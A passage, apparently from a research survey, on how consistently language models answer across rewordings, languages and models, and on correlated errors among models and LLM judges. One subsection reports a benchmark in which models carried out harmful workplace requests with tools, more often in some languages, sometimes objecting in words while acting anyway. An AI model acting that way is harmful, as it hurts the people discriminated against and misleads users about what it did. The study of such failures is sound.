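The model's answers were slightly random, so the other reference point is how often they agreed when it was asked the identical English question twice. For questions about Olympic downhill medallists, the two runs agreed 88.9% of the time, but answers to the original question and an English paraphrase agreed only 61.5% of the time. For one medal, the model correctly named Brigitte Oertli, then named Karin Dedler after the rewording. A low score between English and German may therefore have little to do with German, so to isolate the effect of language, researchers need to measure how much the answers change when they reword the question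 without translating it.

Translating the instructions can itself reduce consistency. In the entailment task, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer on 57.9% of items when only the instruction was translated into German, and on 88.5% when only the sentences were. Because the instruction is repeated with every item, one awkward instruction can make a model seem unable to understand the language. In a reading test, translating the instruction had less effect than translating the passage and question, with 94.1% agreement compared with 84.7%.

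### Errors in the model's own translations

With self-translation, a model may answer differently across languages only because it translated badly. Ohmer and colleagues checked GPT-3.5's translations of sums written out in words, such as "three hundred seventy-five plus twenty-three". The model translated both numbers correctly in 99.6% of the German items but only 81.0% of the Swedish ones. These errors were still too few to explain most of the inconsistency. For the longer tasks, keeping only the best translations changed consistency by less than three percentage points.

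Ohmer and colleagues also replaced the model's translations with professional ones from existing datasets. Consistency fell in six of seven cases, by up to 5.2 points, and rose slightly in the other. They conclude that the model treats its own translations as closer in meaning to the original than the professional ones. Its translations may instead have been easier for it to process. Native speakers found the translated instructions correct but close to the English wording, and would sometimes have phrased them differently. The test may therefore overstate how consistently a model answers questions that German speakers would write.

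A model that misinterprets an English question may also carry the mistake into its own translation, so its answers in the two languages agree because both rest on the same mistake. An independent translation would be more likely to expose it. Using both kinds of translation, as Ohmer and colleagues did, is better than relying on either alone.

### Language equivariance

A forum post, *Alignment from equivariance II*, proposes almost the same test for a different purpose. The post came out of a discussion about describing a model's moral rules mathematically. Philip Kreer and Nicky Case had objected that a small change in wording can alter how a language model represents a sentence, so a rule about sentences might not be a rule about their meaning.

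The proposed solution is to ask a question of the form "Should I do X?" in English, have the model translate it into German and ask again. If the model says "yes" and "ja", or "no" and "nein", it is language-equivariant on that question. In symbols, with T for translation,

f(T(x)) = T(f(x)).

Consistency across languages differs from invariance because the answer changes language along with the question. For longer answers, the model answers in both languages and judges whether the two answers are reasonable translations of each other. The hope is that questions that pass this test will reveal what a model means, independently of its wording.

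The commenter in the one reply shown with the post welcomes the idea but would also look at activity inside the model, including how it changes over a long chain of reasoning. The commenter thinks the hard part is deciding which quantities to measure, because a model's internal features are less well defined than a simple image. The yes-or-no test avoids this difficulty because it needs only the model's outputs.

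A model can pass the yes-or-no test by answering every question with "yes" and "ja", or by giving the same insincere answer in both languages. In the longer version, the model also grades its own answers and may approve two that conflict. Passing shows that an answer is stable under translation, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the answer reflects a rule the model follows. The post's author didn't know how often models would pass. Ohmer and colleagues didn't ask moral questions, but their results suggest that GPT-3.5 would often have failed.

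### When answers should differ

Some answers depend on the country. A model that gives 911 as the emergency number in English and 112 in Italian has probably made a sensible guess about where the user lives. Naming the country in the question removes the ambiguity, and most of the factual tests avoid it by asking about particular people, places or companies.

The choice of facts still affects the result. Ohmer and colleagues asked about writers and companies from five countries and found that GPT-3.5 generally did better when the language matched the country. On Dutch writers, its accuracy in Dutch was almost four percentage points above its average across languages. But Qi and colleagues cite GeoMLAMA, an earlier test of everyday knowledge, in which a country's own language was often not the best one for asking about it. The facts Qi and colleagues used lean towards the Western world, so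 their scores may not hold for facts drawn evenly from all regions.

A model's tone may also differ between languages for good reason, since people don't express sympathy in the same way everywhere. Gupta and colleagues tested whether replies to people seeking emotional support expressed the same kinds of empathy in English and in other languages. Three classifiers checked the replies for emotional warmth, acknowledgement of the person's situation and interest in hearing more, and replies counted as matching only if all three results agreed. GPT-4o's replies matched 82% of the time and Llama-3.1 8B's 45%. A mismatch need not be a fault, and the translation into English may also add or remove warmth. The study included no human check of this part.

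Different spellings of a name can cause false mismatches between answers. Ohmer and colleagues listed accepted forms of each answer, such as Gothenburg, Göteborg and Gotemburgo, or Charles and Charlie Paddock. Ifergan and colleagues required an exact match. Foreign names often have several accepted spellings in scripts such as Hebrew or Devanagari, so this rule may have counted some correct answers as wrong and made the models look less knowledgeable in those languages.

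### Safety behaviour in different languages

The language of a request can also change what a model does with software tools. For *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) wrote 108 harmful workplace requests in Portuguese, such as a request to set a recruitment filter to show only men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated them into English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. Each of 30 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 2026, received the requests with 21 ordinary office tools. o4-mini then judged whether the model had tried to carry out the harmful request.

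The requests came with one of two system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. One told the model to refuse unethical requests, and the other did not. The table gives the number of models that acted harmfully more often than in English and the number that did so less often. The remaining models acted harmfully at the same rate as in English.

| Language | With ethical instructions: more / less often | Without them: more / less often |
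|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 14 / 4 | 18 / 8 |
| Portuguese | 14 / 5 | 13 / 11 |
| Spanish | 10 / 8 | 22 / 4 |
| Chinese | 7 / 9 | 19 / 7 |

After correction for multiple tests, the evidence supports higher rates of harmful actions than in English for Hindi and Portuguese with the ethical instructions, and for Hindi and Spanish without them. The Hindi result without the instructions loses significance when the analysis includes only the 102 scenarios with complete data. Some individual gaps were very large. With the ethical instructions, Llama-3.1 8B acted harmfully on 1.23% of English requests and 40.22% of Hindi ones.

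No bilingual reviewer systematically checked the translations, so a request may have been blunter or vaguer in one language than in another. Bonás and colleagues point out that the Portuguese result can't come from errors in translating into Portuguese, since they wrote the requests in that language. But the English requests they compared it with were translations. If Claude softened or clarified a request when translating it into English, the results in the two languages would differ for that reason.

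These comparisons also use rates, and a rate, like average accuracy, can stay the same while individual outcomes change. Bonás and colleagues released the raw responses, so other researchers could compare them request by request.

Comparing only the text of the replies would miss some of the harm, because a model sometimes objected to a request in its reply but carried it out anyway. The judge put 3.19% of substantive tool calls in Spanish and 16.14% in Chinese in this category. The size of that difference is uncertain, because the human check of the judge covered only 83 cases, all in Portuguese, and confirmed only two thirds of those the judge had put in this category.

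Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no substantive tool calls in response to the harmful requests in any of the five languages. A model that refused every request or couldn't use the tools would produce the same result. A control test rules out both explanations for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which completed all 110 legitimate tasks that used the same tools.

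## What agreement between different models shows

A person who doubts a model's answer can ask another model the same question. If both give Canberra as the capital of Australia, the answer seems more likely to be right. Researchers also treat agreement between models as evidence that an answer is right, but this evidence is weaker the more alike the models are. They also use agreement to measure how alike two models are.

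Agreement between models matters for semantic reliability because researchers use several models together to find bad paraphrases, grade answers and vote on them. These methods work best when the models make different mistakes.

### How much agreement proves

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they also choose at random among the three wrong options, they choose the same one a third of the time, which is 1.3% of all questions. They therefore agree on 65.3% of the questions, and

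P(right | agree) = 0.64 / 0.653 = 98%.

Now suppose that both are wrong on 15% of the questions, and that they then choose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each model is still 80% accurate, so each is wrong alone on 5% and both are right on 75%. They agree on a wrong answer on 0.15 × 0.6 = 9% of the questions, so

P(right | agree) = 0.75 / 0.84 = 89%.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
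|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 75% |
| Both wrong, same option | 1.3% | 9% |
| Both wrong, different options | 2.7% | 6% |
| One right, one wrong | 32% | 10% |
| Total agreement | 65.3% | 84% |
| Right when they agree | 98% | 89% |

The models with shared errors agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct. It is still useful, because the answers they agree on are right 89% of the time, compared with 80% for either model alone. Their disagreement also reveals fewer of the first model's mistakes, 55% compared with 93% when errors are independent.

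For models with accuracies a_1 and a_2 that are both wrong on a share w of the questions and then give the same answer a share s of the time,

P(right | agree) = r / (r + w × s), with r = a_1 + a_2 − 1 + w.

Anyone who wants to treat agreement as evidence needs to estimate w and s for the models and questions at hand.

### How often models make the same mistake

The 60% used for s in this example is a real figure. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) took it from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard where 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choices. The models were from 2025 or earlier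 and included Llama 3.1 and 3.2.

To find out which pairs agree most, Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to the agreement rates:

| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Different companies, average accuracy | 0.602 | 0.398 |
| Same company | +0.022 | +0.066 |
| Same base architecture | not available | +0.076 |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +0.135 | +0.050 |

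The last row is the sum of three of their coefficients, one for each model's accuracy and one for the combination. On HELM, accuracy matters much more than a shared developer, so choosing two strong models from different companies does little to make their errors independent. On Hugging Face, sharing a company or an architecture matters slightly more. Models with different company names may also behave alike. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them.

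The questions may partly explain the effect of accuracy. Strong models get the easy questions right, so the ones that two of them both miss are more likely to contain a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found evidence of both. He gave GPT-4o nine reading-comprehension questions without their passages, and on three it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. When he also removed the questions and left only the answer options, it still strongly preferred some of them.

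Bradley also examined the answers of 37 models to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same option and the answer key marked it wrong. In six of these, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct, so when nearly all models agree on an answer that is marked wrong, that can be a reason to check the question. But such agreement was rare. On most of the 160 questions that all 37 models got wrong, their answers were more divided.

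Some measures of shared error exaggerate it. *ADAGE* (2026), which tests 14 models on analogies between proverbs, reports the share of wrong answers that fall on the most popular wrong option. In Amharic the share was above 0.50, which the study compares with 0.33 for an even spread over three wrong options. But random choices rarely produce an even spread. The models did little better than chance in Amharic, so about ten would have been wrong on a typical question. If ten models choose at random among three options, the most popular one gets a share of 0.49 on average, so the Amharic result may be mostly due to chance.

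*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) provides stronger evidence. Four models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the features of writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of them. If each model were wrong on 20% of the questions, independently of the others, we would expect about five such cases. For independent errors to produce 172, each model would have to be wrong on almost half the questions.

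Shared mistakes also distort scores when one model's answers serve as the answer key for another, because the second model's measured accuracy is then its agreement with the first. In the example above, a model that is 80% accurate would score 65% if the errors were independent and 84% if they were shared. Kim and colleagues ran this test on HELM and found that each model used as the answer key overstated the accuracy of less accurate models and understated that of more accurate ones.

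### Adjusting agreement for accuracy

Two accurate models often agree because they are both often right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of how alike they are. Cohen's kappa corrects for how often each model uses each answer, but not for accuracy. If the two models in the example use all four options equally often, the agreement expected by chance is 25%, and the independent pair has a kappa of 0.54.

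Error consistency, a measure that Geirhos and colleagues developed for image classifiers, corrects for accuracy. It uses the same formula as kappa but compares only whether each answer is right or wrong. Two models that always give different wrong answers therefore count as agreeing perfectly.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that treats different mistakes as disagreement. They call it Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. Let p_1(o) and p_2(o) be the probabilities that the two models give to option o. The observed agreement is

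c_obs = the average over all questions of Σ_o p_1(o) × p_2(o),

which is how often the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Let q_1 and q_2 be the average probabilities they give to the correct option. The expected agreement is

c_exp = q_1 × q_2 + (1 − q_1)(1 − q_2) × the average of 1 / (number of options − 1).

The first term is the chance that both are right and the second the chance that both give the same wrong answer, assuming that they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Then

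CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

A score of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracy would. If the probabilities are unavailable, the chosen option gets a probability of 1. On the two pairs in the example, the measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 65% | 84% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.54 | 0.79 |
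| Error consistency | 0 | 0.69 |
| CAPA | 0 | 0.54 |

Because CAPA uses probabilities, it treats two models with 51% and 49% confidence in an option as nearly identical, even though only one chooses it. But identical models can also score 0. If two copies of a model give the right option a probability of 0.6 on every two-option question, the observed and expected agreement are both 0.52. The score of 0 is correct for sampled answers, whose errors are independent, but with greedy decoding the two copies would always give the same answer. The version without probabilities is therefore easier to interpret for greedy answers.

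Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether LLM judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. Nine judges from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families marked the free-text answers of 39 models as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. A model's score correlated with its similarity to the judge at 0.84 on average. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% compared with 41%).

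Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after the tendency of human interviewers to favour candidates like themselves. But a judge can produce this result without favouring similar models. If it has learned the same error as the model it is grading, it will mark the wrong answer correct whichever model gives it. Choosing a judge from another company therefore doesn't solve the problem if both models have learned the same errors.

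They also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. CAPA doesn't show how much of this similarity comes from the questions, because its expected agreement assumes that models are equally likely to choose any of the wrong options.

### Adjusting for tempting wrong answers

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimate from other models how tempting each wrong option is. They had 38 models, including GPT-5.6 and Granite 4.1, answer the questions of ten benchmarks five times each. Two models then have up to 25 pairs of answers to each question. Their basic score, correlated wrong-answer agreement, is

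CWA = pairs with the same wrong answer / pairs with at least one wrong answer.

This ignores questions that both models get right, while CAPA counts agreement on right and wrong answers alike. To find out how much of the score is chance, they calculate

CWA_exp = p_1 p_2 / (p_1 + p_2 − p_1 p_2) × h,

where p_1 and p_2 are the two models' error rates. The fraction is the chance that both are wrong, given that at least one is. The factor h is how often two wrong answers from the other 36 models match, calculated for each question and then averaged. The corrected score has the familiar form

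κ = (CWA − CWA_exp) / (1 − CWA_exp).

For the pair with shared errors in the example, CWA is 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36. If wrong answers from other models also match 60% of the time, CWA_exp is 0.067 and κ is 0.31. If they match only a third of the time, as random choices would, κ is 0.34. Correcting for tempting wrong options makes little difference here because most of the excess comes from the two models failing the same questions. The formula doesn't adjust for some questions being harder than others, because it uses each model's overall error rate. Tieman and Markou acknowledge that their score combines failing the same questions with choosing the same wrong answer, and separating the two would make it easier to interpret.

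The correction also makes κ unsuitable for deciding whether to trust an answer. If every model picks the same tempting wrong option, h is high and κ discounts the shared mistake as expected, but a user who relies on their agreement still gets a wrong answer. The uncorrected values of w and s determine how strongly agreement supports an answer, while CAPA and κ show whether two models are more alike than expected from their accuracy or from other models' behaviour.

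### How many independent models a group is worth

When models give numerical estimates, we can average them, and the benefit of adding more models has a simple formula. Suppose M models have errors with the same variance σ² and the same correlation ρ between any two of them. The variance of their average error is

(1 / M²) × [M σ² + M(M − 1) ρ σ²] = σ² × (1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M.

The average of n independent errors has variance σ² / n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent models,

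n = M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0, M models are worth M. For any positive ρ, the number can never exceed 1/ρ, however many models we add.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) estimated ρ from Fermi problems, which are questions about quantities that people can only estimate roughly. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and measured each error in powers of ten. The correlation between errors was 0.906 for two answers from the same model and 0.591 for answers from different models.

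| Number of answers | Worth if from different models (ρ = 0.591) | Worth if from one model (ρ = 0.906) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.26 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 1.49 | 1.08 |
| 30 | 1.65 | 1.10 |
| No limit | 1.69 | 1.10 |

Thirty models with this correlation would therefore be equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. Asking a second model helps more than asking the same model again, but most of the benefit comes from the first few models.

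These correlations describe errors across questions. When a model answers the same question repeatedly, its answers vary independently around a common value. That value may be wrong by several powers of ten, and averaging can't correct that error. Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question as well as independent, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

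Different models erred in the same direction on the same questions. All 15 overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this tendency explained a median of only 17% of the variation in a model's typical error across questions. Gaps in the training text or the way the questions were written could also contribute to the shared errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič suspected errors in the answer key for 5.5% of the questions, but removing those questions made little difference.

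Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with groups of the same size that used only one of the models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly better than a group made up only of the mixture's most accurate model. The formula doesn't predict this because it assumes that all the models are equally good. It also leaves out bias in a common direction, which averaging doesn't reduce.

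They also let copies of a model see one another's answers and revise their own over three rounds. The spread of answers within a group shrank by 93%, but the error the answers shared hardly changed. Agreement that appears only after models have read each other's answers is therefore poor evidence that the answer is right.

### Voting across models

The usual way to combine models on multiple-choice questions is to take their most common answer. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, using 15 models and 305 four-option questions written for the study and checked by legal experts.

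| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| Vote of all 15 models | 84.3% |
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| At least one model right | 98.4% |

Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, because the models fail together. This is true if we already know which model is best, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2 all did better than the vote. If we don't know, the vote looks much better, because it scored almost ten percentage points above the average model and beat the other 11 of the 15 models.

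Besides shared errors, equal weighting probably helped make the vote less accurate than Gemini. Command R, with an accuracy of 57.7%, counted as much as Gemini did. A vote among only the four strongest models would show how much of the gap came from including weaker models.

Manrique and colleagues report, as evidence of shared errors, that models which failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This suggests strong overlap, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many models failed each question, because agreement is automatically 100% when only one model fails.

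They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the models together know the answer to nearly every question. Fifteen models guessing at random among four options would do about as well, with at least one right answer on 98.7% of the questions. Like any-wording accuracy, this measure counts lucky guesses, and with 15 models it can't be used to distinguish knowledge from guessing.

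A few of the shared failures came from the test itself. Two of the ten hardest questions referred to a resolution that the models hadn't received, and another had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". The others included questions on disputed points of law and one with an option that combined two other answers.

When Manrique and colleagues grouped the models by how often they chose the same option, the strongest models formed one group, although they came from four companies. The researchers take this to mean that a similar level of competence matters more than shared training. Raw agreement isn't enough to establish this, because accurate models agree on the right answers however their developers trained them. CAPA would be a better basis for such groups.

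### Disagreement as a warning

A second model can still help find errors that the first one makes with confidence. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026), one model, the generator, answers a question, and another, the verifier, reads the question and the answer. The verifier assigns probabilities to the generator's words without writing anything itself, and these probabilities provide two scores.

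Cross-model perplexity (CMP) measures how surprising the verifier finds the answer. If the answer has T tokens y_1 to y_T and p_v is the probability according to the verifier, then

CMP = exp( −(1/T) × Σ_t log p_v(y_t | question, y_1 … y_(t−1)) ).

A two-token answer with token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02 has a CMP of 10, and a completely predictable answer has a CMP of 1. In Gorbett and Jana's example, the generator's answer is that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. The verifier gives "1942" a low probability, so the CMP is high.

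Cross-model entropy (CME) measures how unsure the verifier is at each position in the answer, and averages this over the T positions. Let H_t be the entropy of the verifier's probabilities for the token at position t:

CME = (1/T) × Σ_t H_t.

CME doesn't use the probability of the token the generator chose. When the answer is one token long, CME is therefore the same whichever token the generator chose, so it measures the verifier's uncertainty about the question, not whether the two models disagree.

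Gorbett and Jana tested seven small models from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 3, Mistral and OLMo 3 families, and used the scores to predict which of the generator's answers were wrong. On MMLU, CMP had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the generator's own entropy. The best pair in their selected results was OLMo-7B checked by Qwen-7B, at 0.90. The next table covers the pairs whose verifier was more than five percentage points more accurate than the generator. The models answered the trivia questions in TriviaQA both with and without a supporting text.

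| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA with text | TriviaQA without text | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMP | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| CME | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Verifier writes its own answer and a program compares the two | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples from the generator | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

Comparing the two models' answers worked better than CMP or CME on all four datasets, but the two scores take less computation because the verifier only has to read. The performance gap is largest in mathematics, probably because a verifier computing CMP or CME reads the generator's reasoning before the result, while a verifier that solves the problem itself does not. After a mistaken step in that reasoning, the wrong number may look like the natural conclusion.

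The signal failed when Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B's answers on TriviaQA. CMP had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own entropy reached 0.85. The models' accuracies differed by only one percentage point, and Gorbett and Jana suggest that Qwen shared Mistral's gaps in knowledge.

That explains why CMP would be uninformative, but not why the verifier assigned higher perplexity to right answers than to wrong ones. Wording may be part of the reason. Gorbett and Jana note that CMP can penalise a correct answer if the verifier assigns more probability to different words. Mistral's perplexity on its own answers did even worse, at 0.30, which shared gaps between two models can't explain. If wording is the cause, CMP itself lacks semantic reliability, because it changes with the wording even when the meaning stays the same.

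No pair had a verifier less accurate than its generator, so these results don't show whether a weaker model can check a stronger one. On MMLU, a larger gap in accuracy didn't make CMP more useful, which suggests that a different model of similar ability can be enough for multiple-choice questions. On TriviaQA, CMP did better when the verifier was clearly stronger.

### Similar answers to open-ended requests

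Creative requests have no correct answer, so agreement on them can only show how alike models are. Jiang and colleagues also compared 25 models with one another on their 100 requests. The average embedding similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, reached 0.81 and used some of the same phrases to advertise a collection of iPhone cases. Two Qwen models produced exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

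Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to the single-model figures also applies here. Responses that answered the same request with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, so the lower end of Jiang and colleagues' range is about what we would expect from models that had different ideas about the same topic.

Jiang and colleagues also pooled 50 responses from each of the 25 models to the same request, picked the 50 most similar responses and counted the models that had written them. The average was about eight models. It would be one if every model had its own distinct style and about 22 if the models were indistinguishable. The result is closer to the figure for distinct models, but here too there is no human figure to compare it with. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses to three prompts but didn't use them as a baseline because they suspected that language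 models had written most of them.

Similar open-ended answers don't seem to predict shared factual errors. Tieman and Markou used the same 100 requests to measure how similar their 38 models' responses were in meaning, then compared the models' mistakes on the ten benchmarks. The average κ was 0.141 for the pairs with the most similar responses and 0.139 for those with the least similar.

A different comparison of the same texts worked better. The researchers compressed pairs of responses with a file compressor, which saves more space when two texts contain the same patterns, and removed the part of the result that also appeared when the characters were scrambled. κ fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs on this measure to 0.086 for the least similar. The relationship is modest, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after adjustment for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Nobody has yet tested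 whether choosing models this way makes a vote more accurate.

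## What accuracy, factuality, toxicity and preference benchmarks miss

The common benchmarks grade one answer to each question and average the grades. The average can't show that a model contradicts itself, because detecting a contradiction requires at least two answers to the same question.

Adding more questions doesn't solve this. Let p_i be the share of all possible wordings of question i that lead a model to the right answer. If a benchmark presents each question in one wording chosen at random, its score estimates

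average of p_i,

while the chance that two random wordings of a question bring one right answer and one wrong answer is

average of 2p_i(1 − p_i).

In the invented ten-question test, for example, Models A and B both average 80% across all wordings, but only Model B switches between right and wrong answers when the wording changes. Adding thousands more questions of the same kind wouldn't reveal this difference, but asking each question in two wordings would.

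Comparing a model's total scores on the original and reworded versions of a benchmark can miss inconsistency, because gains and losses cancel. If the model loses 50 right answers and gains 50 others, its score stays the same although 100 results have changed.

### Stable scores and unstable answers

Faghih and colleagues measured both the change in the total and the changes on individual questions, using samples of 1,129 questions from SimpleQA, 511 from TruthfulQA, 989 from GSM8K and 152 from MATH-500. Their 13 models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, two Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 7B and six Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Average accuracy across the paraphrases was usually within five percentage points of accuracy on the original wording, and the largest difference was 7.3 points. The answers to individual questions changed much more.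 These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Change in accuracy with majority vote | Questions whose label changed | Sets with conflicting labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3 | +0.1 | 13.9 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0 | −0.4 | 3.1 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4o, MATH-500 | 79.2 | 0.0 | 9.7 | 11.8 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9 | 0.0 | 23.1 | 39.2 |
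| Qwen-3 1.7B, SimpleQA | 1.1 | −0.5 | 21.8 | 47.2 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, GSM8K | 62.7 | −2.3 | 17.7 | 47.6 |

In the first row, GPT-4.1 lost right answers on 4.3% of questions and gained them on 4.4%, so its accuracy barely changed. On another 5.2%, it switched between a wrong answer and no answer, which doesn't affect accuracy.

Switches between a wrong answer and declining to answer account for nearly all of Qwen-3 1.7B's instability on SimpleQA. The model answered only 11 of 1,026 questions correctly in the original wording. The majority vote lost eight of those and gained three others, but the label changed on 224 questions. On the other 213, the model answered the original wording incorrectly and mostly declined to answer the paraphrases, or the reverse. Accuracy could not fall far because the model had so few correct answers to lose, but users can still get a false answer from one wording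 and "I don't know" from another.

A factuality benchmark that counts refusals separately can detect part of this if someone runs it in several wordings. GPT-4o gave wrong answers to 24.4% of the SimpleQA questions in their original wording and to 19.1% on average across the paraphrases, which it declined to answer more often. So how often a model seems to make things up depends on how the benchmark words its questions.

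Accuracy can also make a remedy look better than it is. Faghih and colleagues had seven models paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering it, and six of them got more questions right. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined to answer far less often. Only GPT-4.1 improved without giving many more wrong answers.

The last column of the table may understate how often labels conflict. The corresponding figure for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA is 21.0%, but the model was right in at least one wording on 85.7% of those questions and in every wording on only 58.5%, so at least 27.2% of the sets must contain conflicting labels. One possible reason is that the 21.0% figure leaves out the original wording.

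The wording of the instructions can matter as well as the wording of the question. In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) tested models on three benchmarks, keeping the questions fixed and using ten different instructions. Mistral Large's accuracy on MATH averaged 70.9% and varied by no more than about three points across the instructions. Yet when its answers to the same problem under different instructions were compared in pairs, only 69.7% of the pairs matched.

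This percentage is less alarming than it looks, because a model would score 70.9% if it solved the same 70.9% of problems every time and never repeated a wrong answer. The more informative result is that at least eight of the ten instructions produced the same answer on only 60% of the problems. To average 70.9%, the model must have solved at least another 15% of the problems under some instructions but not others.

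Not all of these instructions were equivalent, though. Only some called for step-by-step reasoning. One required a single-letter reply and lowered accuracy so much on the two multiple-choice benchmarks that Nalbandyan and colleagues left it out of their analysis. An instruction that discourages reasoning changes the task, so these results overstate how much wording alone matters.

### A less stable model can still be the better one

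Alkaeed and colleagues tested 16 medical and general models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 200 questions from MedQA and DiagnosisQA. GPT-4o-mini reworded each question in ten ways, for example by expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. Of the 2,000 rewordings, 1,761 passed checks by entailment models, LLM judges and a clinician. Depending on the model and the dataset, between 15% and 37% of the questions had at least one rewording that changed whether the model's answer was right.

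The most accurate model on MedQA was also the least stable:

| Model | Accuracy, original wording | Questions on which correctness changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 Biomedical 8B | 72% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 29% | 15% |

The larger model is still the safer choice. Even if it answered all of its unstable questions correctly in the original wording, it would be right in every wording on 72 − 37 = 35% of the questions, which is more than the smaller model got right in one wording. Accuracy works well for choosing between these two models, but it is a poor guide to how far a user can rely on a single answer.

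Reframing the question was among the most disruptive rewordings on both datasets, and replacing clinical terms with lay language caused many changes on MedQA. Abbreviations and the passive voice generally had less effect. The rewordings patients are most likely to use were therefore among the harder ones for the models.

Some of the instability may come from compressing the models' weights to four bits, which the researchers did to save memory. They then tested eight of the models again at full precision. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of DiagnosisQA questions on which correctness changed fell from 20% to 12%, but for Qwen 2.5 7B on MedQA it rose from 18% to 25%. Each dataset had only about 100 questions, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

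### Why scores fall on reworded questions

On some benchmarks, rewording the questions lowers accuracy more often than it raises it. All 13 models that Faghih and colleagues tested did worse on the GSM8K paraphrases than on the original questions, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. A common explanation for such drops is that the models partly memorised the benchmark during training. Faghih and colleagues object that memorising the original wording wouldn't explain why models also get some original questions wrong and their paraphrases right.

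A simpler explanation for GPT-4.1's 4.3-point drop on GSM8K is that some of the paraphrases were bad. The annotators rejected 7.6% of the paraphrases they checked. A model that solves 94% of the problems but misses the expected answer whenever the paraphrase is bad would lose about seven points, so bad paraphrases could account for the whole drop.

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, found a similar fall in a much larger test. They gave 34 models about 53,000 four-option questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, with five paraphrases of each question. The models ranged from the tiny bloom-560m to Mistral Large and GPT-4o-mini. On average, 15% to 30% of the questions received at least two different answers across the six wordings.

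To see how this affected scores, they repeatedly picked one of the six wordings at random for every question and calculated each model's accuracy. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did better on the original wording than on these mixtures, five did about the same and one did worse. These counts don't measure the size of the change. With thousands of questions, the accuracy of a random mixture hardly varies, so even a tiny fall puts a model among the 28. Average accuracy across all the models and benchmarks was 54% on both the first and the last paraphrase, and about 58% on the original questions. The fall is therefore roughly four or five points, though the two averages may not cover exactly the same questions.

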